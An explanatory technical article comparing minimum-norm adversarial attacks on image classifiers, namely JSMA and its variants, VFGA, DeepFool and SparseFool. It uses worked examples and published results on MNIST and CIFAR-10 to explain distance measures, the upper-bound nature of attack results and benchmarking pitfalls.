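# Comparing attacks that seek the smallest adversarial change to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images

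## The problem these attacks try to solve

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "7" or "truck". Most classifiers are neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a network return a wrong label. If the network labelled the original correctly, the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

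A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the label a network gives it, where the norm is a mathematical measure of the change's size. Researchers use these attacks mostly to measure how robust networks are. If an almost invisible change flips the label, the network is fragile around that image. Researchers can also measure how much a defence helps by comparing the size of the change needed with and without it. The best-known early attacks are JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) family, while DLV and some related tools apply methods from software verification to the same problem. Much of the published testing uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images.

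### The images and the networks

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grey picture of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and attack papers usually divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. According to the same page, the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. This matters when comparing attacks, because a paper that attacks "the first 1,000 test images" uses only images from the easier half.

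CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes and trucks. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, 1,024 per colour. An "entry" is one number in such a list. Each pixel has one entry in MNIST and three in CIFAR-10.

The network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. This doesn't change the label, but it can make attacks much harder. With two classes and logits of 20 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 0.999999998, and slightly changing a pixel barely affects that probability, even though the logits may change substantially.

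Most of the attacks assume white-box access, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and every parameter. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend this assumption as conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only see outputs can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original network. White-box access is useful mainly because it lets the attacker compute gradients. One forward pass computes the logits, and one backward pass then computes how fast a chosen logit, or a loss built from the logits, changes with each entry of the image. Each pass counts as one query.

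### The formal problem

Let x be the image, y its correct label, δ the change, and f_c(x) the logit of class c. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the problem in what is now the usual form:

- minimise ‖δ‖, the size of the change,
- subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y, so that the highest logit belongs to a wrong class,
- and to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d, so that each of the d entries stays between 0 and 1.

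The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. It is slightly too lenient because it allows any value within its range, while a stored image allows only 256 levels per entry, about 0.004 apart. Saving the image rounds its values to these levels, which can undo an attack that stops just across the boundary between two classes. Carlini and Wagner round their results to valid levels and, where rounding spoils the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. They note that earlier work had largely ignored rounding, which mattered little while the changes were large.

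The condition on the label makes the problem hard. A network's logits are a highly non-linear function of the image, so the set of images with a wrong label has a complicated shape, and no formula gives the point in it nearest the original image. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that the underlying verification problem is NP-complete (no known method solves every case efficiently), and that exact tools at the time could handle only networks of a few hundred nodes. Every practical attack therefore relies on some kind of approximation.

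### Four ways to measure the size of a change

The formula leaves ‖δ‖ open, and four choices are common:

- L0 is the number of entries that change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

An attack could alter an MNIST image by changing a single pixel by 0.9, nearly from black to white, or by changing 100 pixels by 0.05 each, which leaves a faint smudge over about an eighth of the image.

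| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel by 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 pixels by 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The single-pixel change is smaller than the smudge under L0 and L1, but larger under L2 and L∞. Changing k entries by an amount a each gives an L0 distance of k, an L1 distance of ka, an L2 distance of √k·a and an L∞ distance of a. Changing more entries by the same amount therefore increases L0 in proportion to k, L2 in proportion to √k, and L∞ not at all. An attack designed for one distance will usually look poor under another, which isn't evidence that the attack is weak.

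Fixing one of the four numbers also leaves the others fairly free. The same L1 distance, for example, can come from large changes to a few entries or small changes to many. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, allowed existing attacks a total L1 distance of 4 on each CIFAR-10 image and then capped the change to any single entry. Against one standard network, an attack called APGD succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap. When no entry could change by more than 16/255, about 0.06, it still succeeded on 92.7%, and the median L∞ distance fell by 80%.

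Carlini and Wagner do not say which distance is right, because none of them perfectly measures what people see. For comparing attacks, it matters more that everyone measures the same thing, and even L0 can be counted in two ways. On colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colours change, while JSMA counts each colour separately, so a pixel whose three colours all change can count as 1 or 3. They report both counts when they compare their attack with JSMA.

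### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose an attack on some image returns an adversarial example at L2 distance 2.0. The smallest distance at which the network errs is then at most 2.0, but it could be smaller, because the attack may have missed a closer example. If a second attack on the same image and network returns 1.4, the two results are consistent, and the second gives a better estimate of the smallest distance. This is why an attack that reports a smaller distance on a given image is preferable. Averages over many images need more care, because an attack that fails on the difficult images leaves out their larger distances, which can lower its average.

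A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then ran three new attacks on distilled networks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried, so the earlier attacks had failed to find examples that existed.

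Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how far above the true minimum a good attack ends up, using a very small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran a version of the CW attack on ten images, targeting all nine wrong labels for each, for a total of 90 cases. They then gave each result to Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example lies within a given distance or produces one, and narrowed down the minimum distance by repeated halving. In L∞, the proof finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, compared with an average proved minimum of 0.038. The true minimum was smaller than the attack's distance by an average of 11.6% per case.

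That average is reassuring, but in many cases the proved minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's answer. Carlini and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, which can settle in a local minimum near its starting point even when a lower one exists. A small initial step in the right direction was enough for it to reach the true minimum, but random steps did not help much, and nobody knows the right direction without the proof. The attack's distances were also smaller in the 38 finished cases than in the rest (its average over all 90 was 0.063), and a network thousands of times larger may not behave in the same way. Looser methods of proof leave the true minimum less certain. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's distances on normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks.

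### Which wrong label, and within what budget

Any wrong label satisfies the formal problem above, so the problem is untargeted. A targeted attack has to reach one chosen class t, so the condition becomes argmax_c f_c(x + δ) = t. With ten classes, each image has nine possible targets, and the true untargeted distance is the smallest of the nine targeted distances.

The choice of target can triple the average distance between the original and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target for each image, a random one, and the hardest. For one variant of their L2 attack on MNIST, the average distances on the same network were 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03. Comparing one attack's targeted average with another's untargeted average therefore gives almost no evidence about which attack is better.

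Targets can also help the search. Scionis and colleagues run a separate attack on each of the nine wrong classes in which the network has the most confidence, and accept any misclassification that results. A targeted run can escape a local minimum where an untargeted run would have stopped.

Fixed-budget attacks instead set a maximum size ε for the change and search for any adversarial example within that limit. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe the two kinds of attack as different ways to balance making the network as wrong as possible against keeping the change small. A fixed-budget attack tries to maximize the error within ε, and its objective doesn't favor changes smaller than the limit. A minimum-norm attack seeks a smaller change at the expense of confidence in the wrong label.

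A fixed-budget attack yields a success rate at one ε, such as 8/255 in L∞, the usual value for CIFAR-10. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for every image, and those distances give the success rate at any ε. To plot success rate against ε for AutoAttack, a standard set of four fixed-budget attacks, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten values of ε for each network. The effort seems worthwhile because rankings depend on the budget. In L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as ε varied. A fixed-budget attack can also miss an adversarial example that exists within the budget, and the success rate doesn't reveal this. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that projected gradient descent, a common fixed-budget attack, was far more likely to miss an existing adversarial example when the smallest adversarial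 change was close to ε.

### From the L-BFGS search to the later tools

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in its targeted form with L2 distance. They could not solve it exactly either, so they folded the condition on the label into the quantity to be minimised:

c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with x + δ kept in [0,1]^d.

The loss is small when the network assigns the image to class t. The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalised. If c is too large, the image stays close to the original and its label doesn't change. If c is too small, the image is classified as t but is further from the original than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for many values of c and looks for the one that gives the closest adversarial example. (The paper describes this as finding the minimum c, but with c on the distance term, the closest example should come from the largest c that still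 works.) For each c, the attack minimises using a version of L-BFGS that respects the box constraint. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. It would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning that any local minimum was also a global one, but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

On MNIST, the 2013 search reduced every tested network to 0% accuracy. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average distortion was 0.058. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root, so multiplying by √784 = 28 gives the L2 distance used above, about 1.6. Comparing the unconverted figure with L2 distances would make the search look much better than it was. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times larger than the adversarial changes,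 fooled the same network on only 5% of images, because random sampling rarely hits the directions in which nearby adversarial examples lie.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that training a network on adversarial examples had been impractical because each one required a constrained optimisation that took a lot of computation. The fast gradient sign method computes only one gradient and moves every entry by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. This is quick, but it does not try to find the smallest change.

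The tools compared here return to looking for small changes, but in different ways. JSMA works in L0 and alters one or two pixels at a time until the network returns a chosen label. DeepFool works in L2, accepts any wrong label, and treats the network as linear at each step. Carlini and Wagner report that it finds closer examples than L-BFGS does. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks keep the sum of distance and loss from 2013, but use a better loss and move c to the loss term. They come in L0, L2 and L∞ versions. DLV searches the neighbourhood of an image systematically. Because JSMA and DeepFool try to minimise different quantities, a table that ranks them by a single distance favours one of them.

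## JSMA: changing one or two pixels at a time

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a targeted L0 attack, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA repeatedly estimates how each pixel affects each class, changes the most useful pixel or pair of pixels by a fixed amount, and checks the label. It needs white-box access but not the training data. Because JSMA counts each colour value separately, "pixel" in this section means one entry of the image.

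### How one round works

The Jacobian is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per pixel, so for MNIST it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Each slope gives the rate at which one logit changes as one pixel gets brighter. For a target class t, JSMA reduces each column to two numbers:

- a_i = ∂f_t/∂x_i, the slope of the target's logit,
- b_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂f_j/∂x_i, the slopes of all the other logits added together.

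The saliency score of pixel i is then

S_i = a_i · |b_i| if a_i > 0 and b_i < 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise.

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the output for the target class t and lowers the combined output for the other classes. JSMA changes the highest-scoring pixel by a fixed amount θ, recomputes the Jacobian at the new image and repeats. It stops when the network classifies the image as t, when no usable pixels remain, or when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. A version that darkens pixels uses the same formula with both sign conditions reversed.

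Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, which turns a pixel fully white whatever its original value, because smaller steps made the attack change more pixels. However, the larger steps increase the L2 distance. Wiyatno and Xu measured this tradeoff in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) using M-JSMA, a variant that accepts any wrong label and can brighten or darken pixels. On MNIST, it changed 14.9 pixels on average with steps of 1, at an L2 distance of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and each pixel's total change limited to 0.5, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the L2 distance fell to 1.71.

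### A selection on four pixels

Take a tiny image of four black pixels, A to D, and a network with three classes: the current label y, the target t, and a bystander k. Suppose the logits are 5 for y and 0 for both t and k, and the slopes are as follows. (The values of a and b for pixels B and C come from an example by Papernot and colleagues. The rest are made up.)

| Pixel | Slope of f_t (a) | Slope of f_y | Slope of f_k | Others together (b) | Score |
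|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.0 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |

JSMA would choose D. Pixel B raises the target faster than any other pixel, but it scores zero because it also raises k slightly, which brings b to +0.1.

Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels pass both conditions on their own, so in practice they score pairs. They add the two values of a and the two values of b, then apply the same rule to the sums. B and C offset each other's weak values, and their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, give a score of 26.55, the highest of the six possible pairs.

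### What the search over pairs costs

An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 4,717,056 pairs, about 15 times as many. JSMA scores nearly all of these pairs again in every round.

Scoring the pairs requires no extra queries, because each score is a sum of slopes that the attacker already has. The formula needs only the gradient of the target's logit and the gradient of the other logits' sum, so two backward passes per round are enough. Papernot and colleagues report that building the saliency map took more computation than any other step, so query counts alone understate how much computation JSMA needs.

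Larger groups would give pixels more ways to offset each other's flaws, but an MNIST image already has about 80 million triples. Even pairs become impractical on larger images. Carlini and Wagner estimated that the pairwise attack would take 2^36 operations per round on 299 × 299 ImageNet photographs, and they did not run it. When they scored single pixels instead, the success rate fell sharply.

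### Why JSMA can change too many pixels

Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a best-first search without backtracking. Once a pixel has turned white, JSMA removes it from the search and never checks whether the adversarial example would still work without that change.

The four-pixel example shows how JSMA can miss the smallest change, if we assume for simplicity that the slopes stay constant. When JSMA scores single pixels, it brightens D and then A, which gives the target a logit of 3.0 against 1.5 for y. When it scores pairs, it brightens B and C together and reaches the target class in one step. Both versions return an L0 distance of 2, but brightening B alone would have given the target a logit of 5.0 against 4.1 for y, so the true minimum is 1. In a real network the slopes also change as the image changes, so the slope at a black pixel may poorly predict the effect of turning that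 pixel white.

M-JSMA gives some evidence that picking the move that looks best in each round can lead to a longer attack. It has more moves to choose from in every round than JSMA. In one of Wiyatno and Xu's tests, it changed fewer pixels than JSMA on MNIST (an average of 14.1 against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The JSMA figures use whichever target took the fewest rounds for each image, which is known only after the attacks finish. M-JSMA chooses a move in each round, before it is clear which one leads to the shortest attack.

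Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change and gradually ruling pixels out.

### The original MNIST result

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network that used LeNet, an early convolutional design, and had a test accuracy of 99.41%. They tried to make it misclassify each of 30,000 MNIST images as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 rounds of two pixels each.

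JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of cases. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, and including the failures raises the average to 4.44%. Each adversarial example took less than a second to generate. The darkening version succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 cases. Its average was slightly lower, at 3.62%, but this excludes the roughly one-third of attacks that failed.

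The cap is roughly the point at which people start to misread the digits. In an online test, participants named the right digit for 90% of images with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images. Above that level, they named the right digit for only 71% of images.

The 97% success rate depends on that network as well as on the attack. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran JSMA with the same cap on a LeNet-5 network with 99.49% test accuracy. It succeeded in 87.34% of cases and changed 44.63 pixels on average. On a second LeNet-5, with a test accuracy about half a point lower, it succeeded in 96.7% of cases, so retraining the same design can change the success rate by more than nine points.

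### Logits or probabilities

JSMA can use the slopes of either the logits or the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues chose the logits, arguing that softmax produces extreme slopes that make the saliency map less accurate, but they used the probabilities when they tested defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this with them, and named the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F.

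The softmax version is simpler than its formula makes it look. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount, and b_i always equals −a_i. The score is therefore a_i² for every pixel that helps the target, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest a_i. The attack can find this pair by sorting the pixels instead of searching over pairs.

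JSMA-F also did much better in Wiyatno and Xu's tests on undefended networks. With the easiest target for each image and no cap, both versions always succeeded, but the softmax version changed far fewer pixels: 17.9 against 52.0 on MNIST, and 15.5 against 42.2 on CIFAR-10. A likely reason lies in the slope of the target's probability p_t:

∂p_t/∂x_i = p_t · (∂f_t/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j · ∂f_j/∂x_i).

JSMA-F weights each class in proportion to its probability. In the four-pixel example, y has a probability of about 0.987 and k only 0.007, so B's small effect on k barely matters and B becomes the best pixel. JSMA-Z weights every class equally, including classes with almost no chance of becoming the label. But JSMA-Z changed fewer pixels on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's test, so JSMA-F isn't always better.

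The result reverses for distilled networks because their probabilities barely change when the image changes slightly. Against these networks, Wiyatno and Xu's softmax version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the logit version succeeded on all images from both datasets. A claim that a defence stops JSMA therefore means little unless it specifies which version was tested.

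### The weighted and Taylor variants

Combey and colleagues bring the probabilities into the logit version. Their Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) keeps a_i as it was but replaces b_i with

Σ_{j≠t} p_j · ∂f_j/∂x_i.

They derive this from the slope of log p_t, and argue that there is no point in lowering a class whose probability is already zero. Among the four pixels, B now has a weighted sum of −0.88 and a score of 4.4, ahead of 3.0 for A and 2.0 for D. WJSMA therefore chooses B and reaches the target with one pixel.

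Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also accounts for how much a pixel can still brighten, by multiplying both parts of the score by 1 − x_i. If B were already at 0.8, it could rise by only 0.2, and its score would shrink by a factor of 25 to about 0.18. TJSMA would then choose A, while WJSMA would still choose B. Both variants are still greedy, and neither can undo a change.

For MNIST, Combey and colleagues used the more accurate of their two LeNet-5 networks. For CIFAR-10, they used an all-convolutional network with 83.81% test accuracy. They attacked every test image the networks classified correctly (9,949 from MNIST and 8,381 from CIFAR-10), targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Every attack changed pixels in pairs and ran for at most 56 rounds.

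| Test images | Measure | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST | Mean L0 | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean L0 | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

The means cover only successful attacks, and JSMA fails more often, so the table probably understates the variants' advantage. The choice of network, however, favors the variants. On the less accurate LeNet-5, WJSMA and TJSMA succeeded in more than 99.5% of cases against JSMA's 96.7%, a gap of about three points instead of ten. Combey and colleagues say they preferred the more accurate network partly because it made their attacks look better. The targeted tests also include only one version of JSMA, so they don't show how much of the gain JSMA-F alone would have achieved.

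The saving in pixels nearly disappears on networks trained to resist these attacks. After Combey and colleagues added 20,000 TJSMA examples to the MNIST training set, all three attacks changed between 54.2 and 54.5 pixels on average. TJSMA still succeeded more often than JSMA (87.36% versus 76.42%).

### How much faster?

On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, attacked one at a time on a Tesla P100 graphics processor, JSMA took 3,964 seconds, WJSMA 3,092 and TJSMA 2,797. WJSMA and TJSMA save time by needing fewer rounds, and their extra multiplications take almost no time. In batches of 1,000, all three attacks took about 250 seconds, because a batch runs until its slowest image is finished. TJSMA's 1.41-fold speed advantage over JSMA therefore depends on attacking images one at a time, which is much slower for all three.

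Combey and colleagues make a much larger claim about the CW L0 attack, that WJSMA and TJSMA are more than 50 times faster than it on CIFAR-10. They ran CW on 100 images, and it took an average of about an hour and a half per image to generate nine adversarial examples, one for each wrong class. WJSMA and TJSMA took 100 seconds for the same task, also generating the examples one at a time, which makes them about 54 times faster (5,400 / 100).

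This difference in running time is real, but it may come partly from how the two attacks were programmed. Carlini and Wagner made the JSMA code in CleverHans, a public library of attacks, 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy, so programming alone can produce a difference this large. Combey and colleagues also cite Carlini and Wagner's paper for a speed difference of only 20 times between CW L0 and JSMA on small images. Most of the speed advantage probably comes from JSMA itself, since the new variants were at most 1.41 times faster than JSMA on MNIST.

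CW, the slower attack, also found adversarial examples closer to the original images. It succeeded in 99.89% of cases with a mean L0 distance of 24.97, whereas TJSMA's mean on the full test set was 37.45, about 50% higher. The two means come from different sets of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### VFGA: trying several step sizes

The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) keeps JSMA's greedy loop but drops both the pairs and the fixed step. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, designed it partly because a single-pixel JSMA with full-size steps could get stuck on large images. For a target t, each round works as follows:

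1. Find the best pixel to brighten, with the largest (1 − x_i) · ∂p_t/∂x_i, and the best pixel to darken, with the most negative x_i · ∂p_t/∂x_i.
2. Draw ten random step sizes for each of the two pixels, and cut off any step that would leave the range from 0 to 1.
3. Run the network on the 20 resulting images, keep the one with the highest p_t, and remove the changed pixel from the search.

The untargeted version lowers the probability of the correct label instead.

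The step sizes come from a folded Gaussian, the absolute value of a normally distributed random number, so every step goes in the same direction and the gradient is enough to choose a pixel. With an ordinary Gaussian, steps up and down would be equally likely, so their first-order effects would cancel on average and the attacker would need second derivatives. The standard deviation of the underlying Gaussian equals the pixel's distance from its limit, so about a third of the draws overshoot and are set to the limit. With ten draws, there is about a 98% chance that the candidates include JSMA's full-size step, and VFGA takes a smaller step only when it has a better effect on the network's output.

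Césaire and colleagues tested the untargeted version of VFGA on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with 95.55% accuracy. It succeeded on every correctly classified test image and changed 17.03 values on average, with a median of 11. SparseFool, an L0 attack built on DeepFool, averaged 36.48 and failed on 0.7% of images, though its median was lower, at 9. The Brendel & Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between classes, was slower but averaged 8.33. VFGA therefore changed about twice as many values as necessary, even though it tests its steps before taking them.

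Aiming at a random wrong class was far harder. With ten draws per pixel, VFGA changed a mean of 641 of the 3,072 values and a median of 174. With 100 draws, the mean fell to 154 and the median to 105. TJSMA's mean of 37.45 is much lower, but it excludes failures, and TJSMA gave up after 112 changed values. VFGA had no cap and had to finish every image. Césaire and colleagues did not run JSMA or its variants on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show which attack would change fewer pixels on the same network.

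## DeepFool: stepping to a linear approximation of the class boundary

JSMA changes pixels by a fixed amount and checks the label after each change, whereas DeepFool calculates how far the image has to move to change its label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from linear classifiers, for which an exact formula gives the distance to the nearest class boundary. A neural network behaves almost linearly over short distances, so DeepFool applies the formula, moves the image, and repeats.

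### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes can use a single score, f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the label, and the points where f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary between the classes. Adding r to x changes the score by w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x).

Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

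|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p is the distance that the attacker wants to minimise, and ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of w. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's duals. The score has to move by |f(x)|, so no change smaller than |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q can reach the boundary. Some change always achieves exactly this size, which makes it the true minimum:

distance to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

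Suppose an image has two entries, w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1.

| Distance to minimise | Dual norm of w | Smallest distance | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−1/7, −1/7) |
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |

The L2 solution changes each entry in proportion to its slope, the L∞ solution changes both equally, and the L1 solution changes only the entry with the steepest slope. L0 isn't a true norm and has no dual, but the last row also gives the minimum L0 distance, which is 1 because lowering one entry by 0.25 is enough to reach the boundary. All three changes end exactly on the boundary, and going any further in the same direction flips the label.

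### More classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, each wrong class k has its own boundary with the correct class y, where their logits are equal. The same formula gives the L2 distance to each boundary:

d_k = |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖w_k − w_y‖₂.

The nearest boundary is the one with the smallest d_k, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. For example, if a class's logit is 1 below the correct class's and their gradients differ by a vector of length 2, its boundary is 0.5 away. A class whose logit is 2 below, with a gradient difference of length 10, has a boundary only 0.2 away.

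For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradients at the current image in place of the fixed slopes w:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients.
2. Calculate d_k for each wrong class and choose the smallest.
3. Move the image to that approximate boundary, by |f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖₂² times (∇f_k − ∇f_y).
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

These steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which usually pushes the image across.

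DeepFool computes a separate gradient for each class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. The CleverHans version therefore lets the user choose how many classes to check, a stopping criterion, and a maximum number of iterations, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

### Why DeepFool is fast but can miss the nearest point

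DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which took fewer than three iterations in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't repeat the search with different values of c, as the L-BFGS attack does.

DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds, without searching for a closer one. Each step is the shortest route from the current image to an approximate boundary, but after the first step that image is no longer the original, so the total change may not be the smallest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find a point where a function equals zero. The method is quick, but the point it finds may not be the one nearest the start. They describe DeepFool as greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest change.

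A made-up network with two pixels shows how this can go wrong. Both pixels start black, u and v are their new brightness values, and the label changes when

f(u, v) = 1 − 2u − 8uv

falls below zero. At the start, the slope is −2 for u and 0 for v, because v has no effect while u is zero. DeepFool therefore brightens only u, and reaches the boundary at u = 0.5. Brightening both pixels, to about u = 0.29 and v = 0.19, would reach it at an L2 distance of only 0.34. DeepFool's answer is 46% too far away, even before the overshoot.

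In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) looked for the same problem in real networks. The smallest change should end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. They first shrank DeepFool's changes on 1,000 images for a CIFAR-10 ResNet18. The share that still fooled the network didn't fall sharply until the changes were cut to about 90% of their original length, so many had gone well past the boundary.

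The direction of DeepFool's changes was a bigger problem. A change that meets the boundary at a right angle has a cosine of 1 with the gradient there. DeepFool's changes had a cosine of 0.89 on LeNet, but only 0.14 on ResNet18 and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10. The last two figures correspond to angles of roughly 80 degrees from the gradient, so those changes were almost parallel to the boundary.

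Moving back along the same line corrects overshooting but not a wrong direction. On WRN-28-10, it reduced DeepFool's median L2 distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool found examples at 0.09. Most of DeepFool's excess distance over SuperDeepFool on this network therefore came from going in the wrong direction.

### The 2016 tests

The 2016 DeepFool paper compares the attack with the fast gradient sign method and L-BFGS. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of each change by the L2 length of the image and averaged the results over the test set. A relative distance of 0.20 means the change was, on average, a fifth as long as the image. The times below are for one image on a mid-2015 MacBook Pro without CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics processors.

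| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |

DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS on every network, and its changes to the images were 4% to 23% smaller. The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in size, since two of the four differences in size were below 10%.

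The fast gradient sign method was four to six times faster than DeepFool, but its changes were about 3.5 to 5 times larger. This comparison favours DeepFool in two ways. The fast gradient sign method changes every entry by the same amount, which suits L∞ rather than L2. The method also used the same ε for every image, set to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of them. Many images probably needed a smaller ε, whereas DeepFool found a separate distance for each image.

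Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues removed the first advantage by running an L∞ version of DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method's changes were then about 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's. For LeNet on MNIST, for example, the relative L∞ distances were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method. The single ε probably explains some of the remaining gap.

The choice of attack also affected conclusions about training. Five extra passes of training on DeepFool examples increased the distances DeepFool needed by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Training on fast gradient sign examples sometimes reduced those distances. The team suspected that the changes in these examples were too large, and tested this by doubling and tripling DeepFool's changes before training on them. The resulting network became less robust as the changes grew. This supports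 their explanation, though they used DeepFool both to create the training examples and to measure robustness, which may have exaggerated its benefit.

### SparseFool: changing only a few pixels

In the linear example, the L1 solution changed a single entry. An L1 version of DeepFool should therefore find adversarial examples with few changed pixels, but it often pushes those pixels outside the valid range. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried this version on a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The attack fooled the network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but its success rate fell to 13% after they clipped the pixels to valid values.

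SparseFool handles this limit by changing one entry at a time. In the linear example, suppose the second entry starts at 0.1, so it can't fall by the required 0.25. SparseFool lowers it to zero, which reduces the score from 1 to 0.6. It then lowers the entry with the next steepest slope by 0.2, which brings the score to zero. The attack has changed two entries, and both remain valid.

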